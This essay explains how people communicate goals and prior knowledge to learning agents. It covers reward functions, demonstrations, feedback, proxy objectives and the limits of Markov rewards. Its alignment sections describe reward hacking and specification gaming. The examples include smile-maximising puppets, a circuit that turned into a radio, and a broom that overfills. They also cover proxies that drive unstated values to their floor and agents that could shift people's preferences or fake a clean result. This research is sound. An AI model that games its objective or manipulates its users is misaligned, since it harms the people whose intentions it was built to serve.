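# Communicating Human Goals and Prior Knowledge to Learning Agents

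## Goals, prior knowledge and the learning agent

A learning agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and learns from the results. Examples include a chess program that improves by playing itself and a robot that gets better at grasping objects with practice. Somebody still has to specify the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to teach these systems, starts from the premise that people decide what the machine should learn to do, while the machine does the learning and acting.

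A person instructing a learning agent has a goal to communicate, which is what they want achieved, including outcomes they want avoided but may not think to mention. They usually also have prior knowledge to communicate, about the world or about good ways to do the task. If the task is making tea, the goal might include that the tea should be hot, and the prior knowledge might include that the switch on the kettle sticks. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, see communicating goals as their central problem, because an agent that optimises well will act on any omissions or errors in what it was told.

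### Reinforcement learning in words and symbols

Most work on communicating goals and prior knowledge to learning agents uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. At each step, the agent observes the current state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a reward. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to try different actions and learn which ones bring the most reward over the long run. This can mean accepting a loss now for a larger gain later.

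Zhang and colleagues use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as their example. The state is the picture on the screen, or the last few pictures to show movement. The actions are the player's available moves, and the reward is the game score. Researchers regard the game as one of the hardest in the Atari collection because points come so rarely that an agent can try actions for a very long time without earning any reward to learn from.

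The standard mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which has five parts, $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward function, which gives a number to each such step.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

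The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything that matters, which limits what a person can ask for. If a robot's state includes its position but not whether its wheels are muddy, no reward function over those states and actions can distinguish a muddy crossing of the room from a clean one.

The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

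$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, while with $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, $\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)]$. Many algorithms search for it using a value function, $V^\pi(s)$, the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$.

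In this notation, a person has to express their goal through $R$ and, to a lesser extent, $\gamma$. Prior knowledge is information about $P$ (what the world is like) or about which policies are good (how to do the task).

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise designers to keep goals and prior knowledge apart. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes their advice that reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

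In chess, for example, the goal is to win. A designer who knows that winners tend to capture a lot of pieces might add a reward for each capture, and the agent might then learn to collect these rewards while losing the game. The designer's knowledge of chess is correct, but it is better placed in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates than in the reward function, because experience can overwrite both.

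Designers seldom follow the advice, as Booth and colleagues point out, and their reason is respectable: an agent has trouble learning from a reward that arrives only on success. (Sutton and Barto don't always follow it either. One of their own algorithms adds a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration.)

Booth and colleagues run their experiments in a small grid world where the goal and the prior knowledge are easy to tell apart. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent's task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random with probability 0.1 on each step. The goal is to stay fed, and the prior knowledge is that the agent will have to drink before it can eat. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger expresses only the goal. Adding some reward for quenched thirst lets many algorithms learn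 the task faster. But if the designer sets that reward so high that being hungry with thirst quenched gives at least as much reward as being fed, the best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking, which was meant only as a step toward the goal. Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and some forms of it provably avoid this problem.

### The robot and the carpet

Suppose a robot with muddy wheels has to reach a door. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses a carpet, while a detour around the carpet takes 8 steps. The robot's owner writes a reward function that gives 20 for arriving and −1 for every step, with no discounting. The direct route has a return of $20 - 4 = 16$ and the detour has a return of $20 - 8 = 12$, so a robot that learns well will drive across the carpet.

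The owner also minds about the carpet. Suppose that a muddy crossing is as bad, to them, as losing 10 points.

| Route | Steps | Return as written | Return with the carpet included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, across the carpet | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Detour | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Leaving one term out of the reward function reverses the robot's choice. The robot learned correctly, since it found the best policy for the function it had, and a better learner would have found the same policy sooner. The size of the missing term also matters, because the detour that saves the carpet loses 4 points, and an owner who put the damage at 3 points would have had no complaint.

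The discount factor $\gamma$ also helps communicate the goal. Booth and colleagues note that it formally belongs to the description of the environment, but that people typically choose it to suit the learning algorithm. With $\gamma = 0.9$ in the carpet room, the returns under the reward function as written fall to about 11.1 for the direct route and 3.9 for the detour. The detour's return falls further because that route delays the large reward at the door. If the mud reaches the carpet on the robot's second step, the penalty for the damage must now exceed about 8 for the detour to have the higher return. An owner who included a penalty of 6 in the reward function would therefore get a clean carpet with $\gamma = 1$ but a muddy one with $\gamma = 0.9$.

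People also misunderstand what a reward is. Booth and colleagues watched 30 experts design reward functions and found that they typically treated reward as a rating of each step. The algorithm instead adds up the rewards from all the steps. In the carpet room, a designer who thinks "a step towards the door is good" might give each step +1 instead of −1. The direct route then earns a total of 24 and the detour 28, and a robot that wandered around before reaching the door would score higher than either.

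The same words can express a goal or prior knowledge. "Go round the carpet" is part of the goal if the owner is worried about stains, and prior knowledge if the owner thinks that wheels slip on carpet. A few trial runs could refute the belief about slipping, but not the owner's wish for a clean carpet. An agent that mistakes a worry about stains for a belief about slipping will test the carpet, find that its wheels grip, and drive across. An agent that makes the opposite mistake will keep taking the detour, losing 4 points a trip, even though its wheels would grip the carpet.

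What a person leaves out depends on what they believe about the robot. In the model used by *Goal Alignment* (2023), the human who assigns the task may have different beliefs from the robot about the current state and about what the robot can do. An owner who thinks the wheels are dry will say "go to the door" and believe that is all they need to say. The paper replaces reward functions with plain goals such as "be at the door", on the grounds that people find goals much easier to specify (there is psychological evidence that they plan in goals and subgoals). Even then, a correctly stated goal can lead to an outcome the person didn't expect, because the robot's options differ from the ones they had in mind.

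The carpet room closely resembles an example in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, where Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) illustrate their theory of reward learning with a grid world around a rug. Their reward function has separate weights for avoiding the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal. Separating the first two weights is sensible because many owners would be happy to have a clean robot on the rug.

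### The channels

Human guidance is any signal by which a person directs a learning agent. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues named reward functions and demonstrations as the most common ways of specifying a task. Usually, the person demonstrates by performing the task while the agent records both the states and the actions. The agent can take the demonstration as showing how to do the task and copy the actions directly, which is called behavioural cloning. One team put cameras on a hiker, labelled the images with the direction in which the hiker walked, and trained a quadrotor on them until it could fly along a forest trail. An agent can instead treat the demonstration as evidence of what the person wants. It infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated actions the best ones, then optimises that function.

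Both channels demand some skill. A person may be unable to write a reward function and equally unable to do the task. The 2021 survey and its shorter predecessor, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, therefore cover five other forms of guidance:

| Form | What the person provides | What the agent has to learn | In the carpet room |
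| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluative feedback | A rating of the agent's actions as they happen | How to change its policy so that later behaviour suits the person better | The owner presses "bad" when the wheels touch the carpet |
| Preferences | A choice between two trajectories | A reward function or policy that fits the choices | The owner watches both routes and picks the detour |
| High-level goals | The next subgoal, without the movements | Which subgoal to choose, and how to reach it | "First the bookcase, then the door" |
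| Demonstrations without actions | A sequence of states, often on video | A policy, although the actions are missing | The robot's training data include a film of the owner walking round the carpet |
| Attention | A record of where the person looks | Which features matter, as well as what to do | An eye tracker records glances at the carpet's edge |

In The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs*, Ruohan Zhang and Dhruva Bansal illustrate all five kinds of guidance with the training of Zhang's dog. Zhang says "good girl!" at the right moment, shows a clear preference for the pee pad over the floor, points at the toy to fetch, and trains her to look where he points. She also watches him open the treat jar and can copy him using her teeth instead of hands.

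Ratings and preferences are attractive because judging is easier than doing. The 2019 survey reports an experiment in which people trained an agent by rating its play, then played the game themselves and did worse than the agent. With high-level goals, people name the next place to reach, which they are good at, and the agent works out the movements by trial and error. This works well for navigation but badly for Tetris, where Zhang and Bansal observe that showing the moves is easier than stating the goals behind them. Demonstrations without recorded actions would let agents learn from the enormous amount of video online, but the agent would have to infer what the person did from what changed on the screen, and the person's body differs from its own.

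It isn't obvious whether these signals communicate goals or prior knowledge. The 2019 and 2021 surveys cover the same five forms of guidance, but the first introduces guidance as domain knowledge that speeds up learning, while the second opens with the need to specify the task and mentions speed as a further benefit. Researchers also interpret evaluative feedback differently. Some treat a press of the "good" button as reward, which makes it a statement about the goal. Others treat it as a label meaning "that was the right action", which makes it advice on how to proceed. In a method called COACH, it means "better than what you usually do", which would explain why trainers stop praising an action once it has become routine. These interpretations lead to different learning rules. In experiments with artificial feedback, whether the rules converged depended critically on whether the feedback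 had the meaning their designers assumed.

The five forms leave out some options, such as pushing a robot's arm onto a better path. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes such a correction from a demonstration because it improves on a particular trajectory, while a demonstration doesn't need one to start from. Jeon and colleagues also include signals that nobody meant to send. For example, switching a robot off is evidence that it was about to do something bad, and a row of shoes by the door is evidence that somebody wants them there.

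Natural language became the main way to communicate with deployed agents only recently. In 2019, *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication* still described using natural language to convey wishes to agents as something that would be useful "eventually". *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of agents built on large language models, counts written instructions and critiques as standard forms of guidance. A single sentence can now convey both goals and prior knowledge, as in "Get to the door, keep the mud off the carpet, and watch the left wheel, because it sticks."

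## Why communicating goals is treated as central to alignment

By 1960, learning machines could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, considers what such machines might do with larger jobs. He describes a bottle factory, set to maximize productivity, that bankrupts its owner before he realizes he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also warns that a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of the country's survival, if the rules for victory differed from what the country wanted.

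Wiener thought that people working with a machine should expect unsatisfactory results if they haven't conveyed the whole purpose to it. He thought the danger was greatest when the machine acts too fast for anyone to step in. In that case, he wrote, people had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

Later writers extended this warning into an argument with four premises:

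1. Outside games, the objective of a task exists only in people's intentions.
2. People can state only part of that objective.
3. A strong optimiser will often push whatever they left unstated to an extreme.
4. The same omission therefore costs more as the agent becomes more capable.

If all four hold, then better optimisation without better communication makes outcomes worse, which is why many alignment researchers put communication first.

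### An objective that only people have

Unlike an Atari game, answering emails or running a business doesn't come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from this difference and defines the agent alignment problem as the question of how people can create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Formally, the agent makes a sequence of decisions in an environment that supplies no reward, and it can exchange some kind of message with the user. A solution is a policy that behaves as the user intends. The environment alone can't determine that policy, because two owners of identical rooms may want different things done in them.

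AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, once turned a game in its favour with a move that no human would have recommended. Other agents have surprised their designers by exploiting bugs in the simulator. Both kinds of behaviour are unexpected and score well, and only the designers' intentions distinguish the brilliant move from the failure.

In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) draws the more radical conclusion that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what those objectives are. He and others formalise this idea as an assistance game. It would replace what he calls the "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. He thinks the standard model takes a definition of intelligence that suits humans, who already have their own objectives, and applies it to machines, which have only the objectives people put into them. Russell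 accepts fixed objectives for artificial puzzles and games, where designers can specify everything that matters. They can't do this for recommending medical treatments, because the preferences of the patient, the family and the hospital differ from case to case.

This premise is weak because it assumes that the person has a definite objective. Russell himself notes that preferences change with experience, which leaves open whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that people may have poor introspective access to their own goals. Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whose preferences count when several people disagree. None of this helps a designer who wants to write down a fixed objective, but it means that part of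 what the person is supposed to communicate may not exist until they have thought about it.

### How much people can state

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues, opens with the need to communicate complex goals to reinforcement learning systems. It gives the example of wanting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to write one that identifies a well-scrambled egg. If the reward is only a rough approximation, the robot will often maximise it without doing what the person wanted. But the person can recognise a well-scrambled egg when they see one, and the paper's method is to learn the reward function from such judgements.

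Leike and colleagues point out that if acceptable behaviour exists, so does a correct reward function, because one can in principle reward exactly that behaviour. So the difficulty is conveying the function. Economists have studied a similar difficulty in contracts, which seldom cover every eventuality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list the reasons economists give: the parties make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and drafting every clause costs too much.

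Soares relies on a stronger thesis, that human values are both complex and fragile. "Complex" means that no simple principle generates all of them. "Fragile" means that getting one dimension wrong, such as showing too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. He takes this thesis from Eliezer Yudkowsky and doesn't defend it in the paper. Omissions make outcomes worse as long as people leave out some things that matter, but the claim that an omission could destroy nearly all their value depends on fragility or something close to it.

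People may also be able to convey a goal that they cannot state. For example, nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but people can label examples and train a system to recognise them. Soares suggests the same indirect approach for values. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that machines can learn user intentions accurately enough, reasoning that most humans manage to learn what other people want.

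But learning from examples can reproduce the original omission. Suppose people prepare training data by labelling scenes of real happiness as good and scenes of real suffering as bad. Soares finds it plausible that they could leave out examples, labelled as worthless, of mechanical puppets that imitate happiness. The simplest pattern that fits the data might then be that anything human-shaped that proclaims happiness is valuable.

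### Why the unstated part goes to extremes

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that an optimiser whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Alignment researchers still quote this statement of the third premise.

A proposal from 2001 shows how this can happen. Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system to bring about as many of those emotions as possible. Soares considers three quantities: how many human-shaped objects show signs of positive emotion, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. In ordinary experience these go together, because nearly everything that smiles like a person is a person about two metres tall. The objective counts only the number of smiles that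 the recogniser detects. Smaller figures leave room for more of them, so the optimum is an enormous quantity of tiny, cheap animatronic puppets. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

Each patch to the objective blocks one route to a high count, but the system keeps searching for others. If the designers require real humans, the system can drug them. If they forbid drugs, it can directly stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

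Soares also gives a real example. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate designs, to develop an oscillating circuit. They ran it on physical hardware without specifying that the design should exclude signals from nearby machines, and it used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio to amplify those signals. If they had run it on an abstract model of the board containing only the features that people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator.

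Russell's "often" is important because an omitted variable moves towards an extreme when that gets the agent more of what its objective rewards. The robot in the carpet room muddied the carpet because it lay on the shortest route. If the carpet had been in another corner, the same omission from the reward function would have done no harm.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when such trade-offs are certain to end badly. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_L)$. A person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.

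The person can mention only $J < L$ of the attributes and gives the robot a proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ that depends on those alone. The robot then changes the world continuously, moving the proxy towards its highest feasible value. The person knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

If the process settles at some final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy does mention. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

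Their example is a system that recommends content on a social platform. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. For a numerical example, suppose that the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system trades diversity and well-being evenly for revenue and engagement.

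| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy keeps rising, while utility rises and then falls below where it started. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example themselves, utility grew, levelled off and then dropped, and every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually produced a loss.

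Their main theorem concerns how bad this can get. Suppose that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to $u$ or lower, for any $u$ one cares to name, as long as some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. To see why, take all the feasible states worth at least $u$ to the person. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy value. Starting from that state, the robot can lower the unmentioned attribute further and spend the proceeds on a mentioned one. The result has a higher proxy value than every state worth at least $u$, so it must itself be worth less than $u$. The theorem also runs the other way: without compactness, some incomplete proxy has an optimisation path that keeps returning utility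 to an acceptable level.

Compactness roughly means that changing the world in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. This holds when each further trade is worse than the last, because returns diminish or each gain requires a larger sacrifice. It fails if, for instance, the person would always swap one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue and the world always allows trades at exactly that rate. The robot could then increase revenue forever without making the person worse off.

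The floor on each attribute matters just as much. In the table, utility stops falling at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't go below 0. A platform that started with a value of 1 for everything, and so a utility of 4, would end up better off with the incomplete proxy than with no optimisation. Harm can be unbounded only if some omitted attribute can get very bad and the robot never stops. A robot that stopped partway through the table would have left its designers considerably better off.

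### Whether capability makes omissions costlier

That last observation complicates the fourth premise. If a weak optimiser stops partway and a strong one continues to the end, greater capability turns a useful proxy into a harmful one. But until the proxy becomes harmful, more capability is better.

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk Soares gave at Google, argues for the premise using the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom is treated as a program, its objective is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's own objective would also include −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death, among many other terms. The broom maximises its *expected* score, so even though the score cannot exceed 1, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has effort to spare will fetch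 more water in case there is a leak. A less capable broom would have stopped once the cauldron was full because it could do no more.

Leike and colleagues expect a higher-performing agent to be more likely to produce surprising, unintended behaviour, but they note that it may also be better at avoiding unsafe states. They also think the difficulty depends on the task. An agent that chooses music has fewer ways to do damage than one that cleans a room, and a single robot arm is more constrained than an agent with a web browser. Capability hardly matters in the carpet room, because a better learner can't leave more mud than a robot that has already found the four-step route. The premise holds only if greater capability gives an agent options that a weaker one lacks.

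Soares responds to the common objection that a sufficiently capable agent would work out what people meant. He grants that it might, but argues that knowing what people meant isn't the same as caring about it. Humans know that sex evolved for reproduction, for example, but they use contraception anyway. Some researchers claim that language models already understand human values, but even if they do, somebody still has to build systems that act on that understanding.

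None of this measures how the harm from an omission grows with capability. The broom is a thought experiment, and the theorem describes the outcome of unlimited optimisation but not how quickly a more capable agent reaches it.

### Correcting the objective along the way

The theorem assumes that the person writes one proxy and does not intervene again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

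With no further assumptions, this achieves nothing. The robot might wreck diversity for a sliver of revenue before the first check, so the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, one that lowers an unmentioned attribute only to gain more of a mentioned one. They also define the sensitivity of an attribute,

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \left( \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i} \right)^{-1},$$

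which is how much utility the person gets from spending a little more of the limited resource on attribute $i$. If the person builds the proxy from the $J$ most sensitive attributes, then any increase in the proxy close to the current state is also a real increase in utility.

On the recommendation platform, the sensitivity of an attribute is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to mention the first pair. When all four values reach 5, the sensitivities are equal. If the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 6, diversity and well-being fall to about 3.7 and become the more sensitive pair. The most useful thing to tell the system has then changed, even though the proxy is the same. Updating helps because a person who can mention only two attributes at a time can choose the two that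 currently matter most.

The guarantee requires the robot to be slow. If it moves at a speed below $\varepsilon$ and the checks come every $\delta$ units of time, it travels less than $\varepsilon\delta$ between checks, and that distance must be short enough to keep it within the region where the current proxy is reliable. This condition formalizes Wiener's worry about machines that outpace their operators. The robot must also leave the person free to change the proxy.

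In practice, the hardest requirement to meet may be the person's knowledge. In the model, the person sees the whole state and knows how much they value each part of it. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely challenging to measure, and designers who left it out for that reason may not notice when it becomes what matters most. The paper's other remedy is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The robot would then have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down. If both remedies were available, there would be no need to alternate between them. A person who repeatedly named the most and least sensitive attributes, while the robot held the rest constant, would eventually reach the best feasible state.

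### Is a misunderstanding an alignment failure?

Leike and colleagues define alignment in terms of behaviour, so an agent that misunderstands its user and does the wrong thing has failed. In 2018 Christiano proposed a narrower definition, now usually called intent alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. It may still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about the person's preferences. Christiano counts these as failures of knowledge or ability, and correcting them would make the AI better but not more aligned.

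Two robots can leave the same mud on a carpet for different reasons. The first maximises the reward function its owner wrote, which doesn't mention the carpet. The second is trying to do what the owner wants but hasn't realised that the owner minds about mud. Both fail in the same way, but on Christiano's definition only the first is misaligned, while the second has made a mistake. The difference matters in practice when the owner complains, because the second robot learns something about what the owner wants and goes around the carpet next time, whereas the first keeps crossing it until somebody changes its reward function.

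This is a good reason to treat the two problems separately. An agent that is trying to help has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections, so many gaps in its instructions will close over time. Improving communication then seems largely a matter of making the agent more competent at understanding people and judging when a question is worth the interruption. Christiano considers the agent's motive the more urgent problem and expects it to need different techniques.

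The reply is that a misunderstanding can do serious harm even if it is classed as a failure of competence. A well-meaning agent that acts quickly and irreversibly may finish before its owner can object. It could also change what people want, for example by giving them persuasive but mistaken moral arguments, and then take their agreement as confirmation. Classing these problems as competence failures also doesn't show that ordinary progress will solve them, since an agent could become excellent at engineering while remaining poor at telling what people would want on reflection.

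The narrow definition also keeps part of the communication problem inside alignment, because designers get an agent to try to do what people want largely through training, with reward functions, demonstrations and feedback. If those signals reward the appearance of a clean carpet, training may produce an agent that tries to make carpets look clean. Telling an agent about mud may concern only its competence if it already tries to do what people want, but producing such an agent still depends on what its designers communicate.

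## Stating the goal as a reward function

The most direct way to tell a reinforcement learning agent what to achieve is to write its reward function by hand, which researchers call reward specification. The reward function, together with a discount factor, ranks trajectories by their returns. The person who wrote it also ranks outcomes, from most to least preferred. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* calls a reward function perfectly aligned if the two rankings match.

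They have to match for gambles as well as for certain outcomes. If $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are probability distributions over trajectories, and $\eta_A \succsim \eta_B$ means that the person likes $\eta_A$ at least as much as $\eta_B$, then alignment requires, for every such pair,

$$\eta_A \succsim \eta_B \iff \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \eta_A}[G(\tau)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \eta_B}[G(\tau)].$$

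Knox illustrates this with a self-driving car. Suppose a safe arrival has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. These returns put the three outcomes in the right order. But a car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Most people would leave the car parked. For the reward function to rank parking above this gamble, a crash would need a return below −90.

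A reward function can also be misaligned even when its best policy is the right one. Suppose an agent in a grid has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step makes the return equal to minus the time taken, which is what the person cares about. A second reward function might give 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step, so that the return counts wrong moves. The fastest route is still the best one. But an agent that steps away from the goal and back again makes one wrong move, while an agent that bumps into a wall twice makes two. Both waste two steps, so the person has no reason to prefer either, yet the second reward function gives the first agent a higher return. It also stops working if somebody moves the goal, because the designer built the directions into it.

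Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't affect the ranking, but adding the same number to every reward can change it unless all the trajectories have the same length. In the carpet room, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 put the detour ahead of the direct route.

### What rewards can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If he is right, then whenever a reward function fails to communicate a designer's goal, some other reward function would have worked.

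Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that it is true if the goal is a particular policy with one correct action in each state, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for the correct action and −1 for anything else. But the designer must then know the correct action in every state, which leaves the agent nothing to work out.

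The hypothesis is harder to satisfy if a goal is a set of preferences over outcomes and gambles. The same paper shows that even when preferences meet the standard axioms of rational choice, representing them may require a second signal besides reward, which multiplies later rewards. A plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise lists the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

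People may well violate some of these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies two kinds of preference that a reward function can't represent. One is incomparability, where a person can't rank two outcomes but doesn't regard them as equally good. Returns are numbers, so two returns are either equal or one is higher. The other is incommensurability. A person may think that no saving in journey time could make up for an injury, but if the reward function has a finite penalty for injuries and a finite reward for each minute saved, enough minutes will outweigh an injury. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when rewards can express three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those in which the person cares about risk, and those that concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

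In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to an agent, Bob, through rewards alone. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. The rewards must be Markov, meaning that each depends only on the current step. For each of these three kinds of task, the paper proves that there are some that no Markov reward function can express.

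For example, suppose a robot paints the hall and then the kitchen, each either red or blue. Its owner wants the rooms to be different colours and doesn't mind which is red. The robot's state includes which room it is in, but not what colour it used before. The designer must therefore choose four rewards: $h_R$ and $h_B$ for painting the hall red or blue, and $k_R$ and $k_B$ for the kitchen.

| Hall | Kitchen | Acceptable? | Return |
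| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Blue | Yes | $h_R + k_B$ |
| Blue | Red | Yes | $h_B + k_R$ |
| Red | Red | No | $h_R + k_R$ |
| Blue | Blue | No | $h_B + k_B$ |

The two acceptable returns add up to $h_R + h_B + k_R + k_B$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable returns were higher than both unacceptable returns, the first total would be larger than the second. The totals are equal, so no choice of numbers expresses "different colours". Abel and colleagues give a two-state example with the same structure. They also give a more natural example, in which the state is only the agent's position in a grid and no reward function expresses "always move in the same direction".

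The owner could solve this by adding the colour of the hall to the robot's state, since the reward in the kitchen could then depend on it. So the result is about rewards and states together. But the designer has to notice that the state lacks something, and a state that records the entire history would be far too large to learn from.

If the owner objects only to two blue rooms, the designer can express only part of this preference. Giving the other three outcomes equal returns would force two blue rooms to have the same return. A reward of 1 for each red room ranks two blue rooms last, with a return of 0, compared with 1 for mixed colours and 2 for two red rooms. The robot will then always paint both rooms red. The owner finds this acceptable, but the reward function has added a preference for red that the owner never had.

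Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that take a task and an environment and either find a reward function that expresses the task or report that none exists. They ran one of them on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want, so we can't infer from this how often real goals are inexpressible. The algorithms need the acceptable policies or the ranking as input, so they are of limited help to someone who doesn't know what good behaviour looks like.

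Of more practical concern, they also prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them. Alice therefore needs to know where Bob will work.

### How experts write rewards

Most designers write a reward function, train an agent on it, look at what the agent does, and adjust the numbers. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% reported using trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

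In this process, the designer judges each reward function by how well one algorithm learns from it, so the numbers may end up suiting the algorithm as much as the task. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They tested for it in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world with food and water. A reward function there consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

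Researchers built 5,196 reward functions from nine possible values, leaving out some that obviously rewarded endless drinking. They trained agents on each one with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a designer who found the best reward function for one setting would have learned almost nothing about which was best for another.

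One reward function gave −1 for every combination of hunger and thirst except being fed and not thirsty, which earned 0.1. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps over 2,000 episodes, compared with only 5,000 to 20,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions, and most of the rankings were again close to unrelated. The exception was PPO and A2C, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.25. For both, the best reward function was the plain measure of success, which gives 1 for each fed step and 0 otherwise.

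If researchers tune a reward function using their own algorithm and then compare that algorithm with a rival on the same reward function, the rival starts at a disadvantage.

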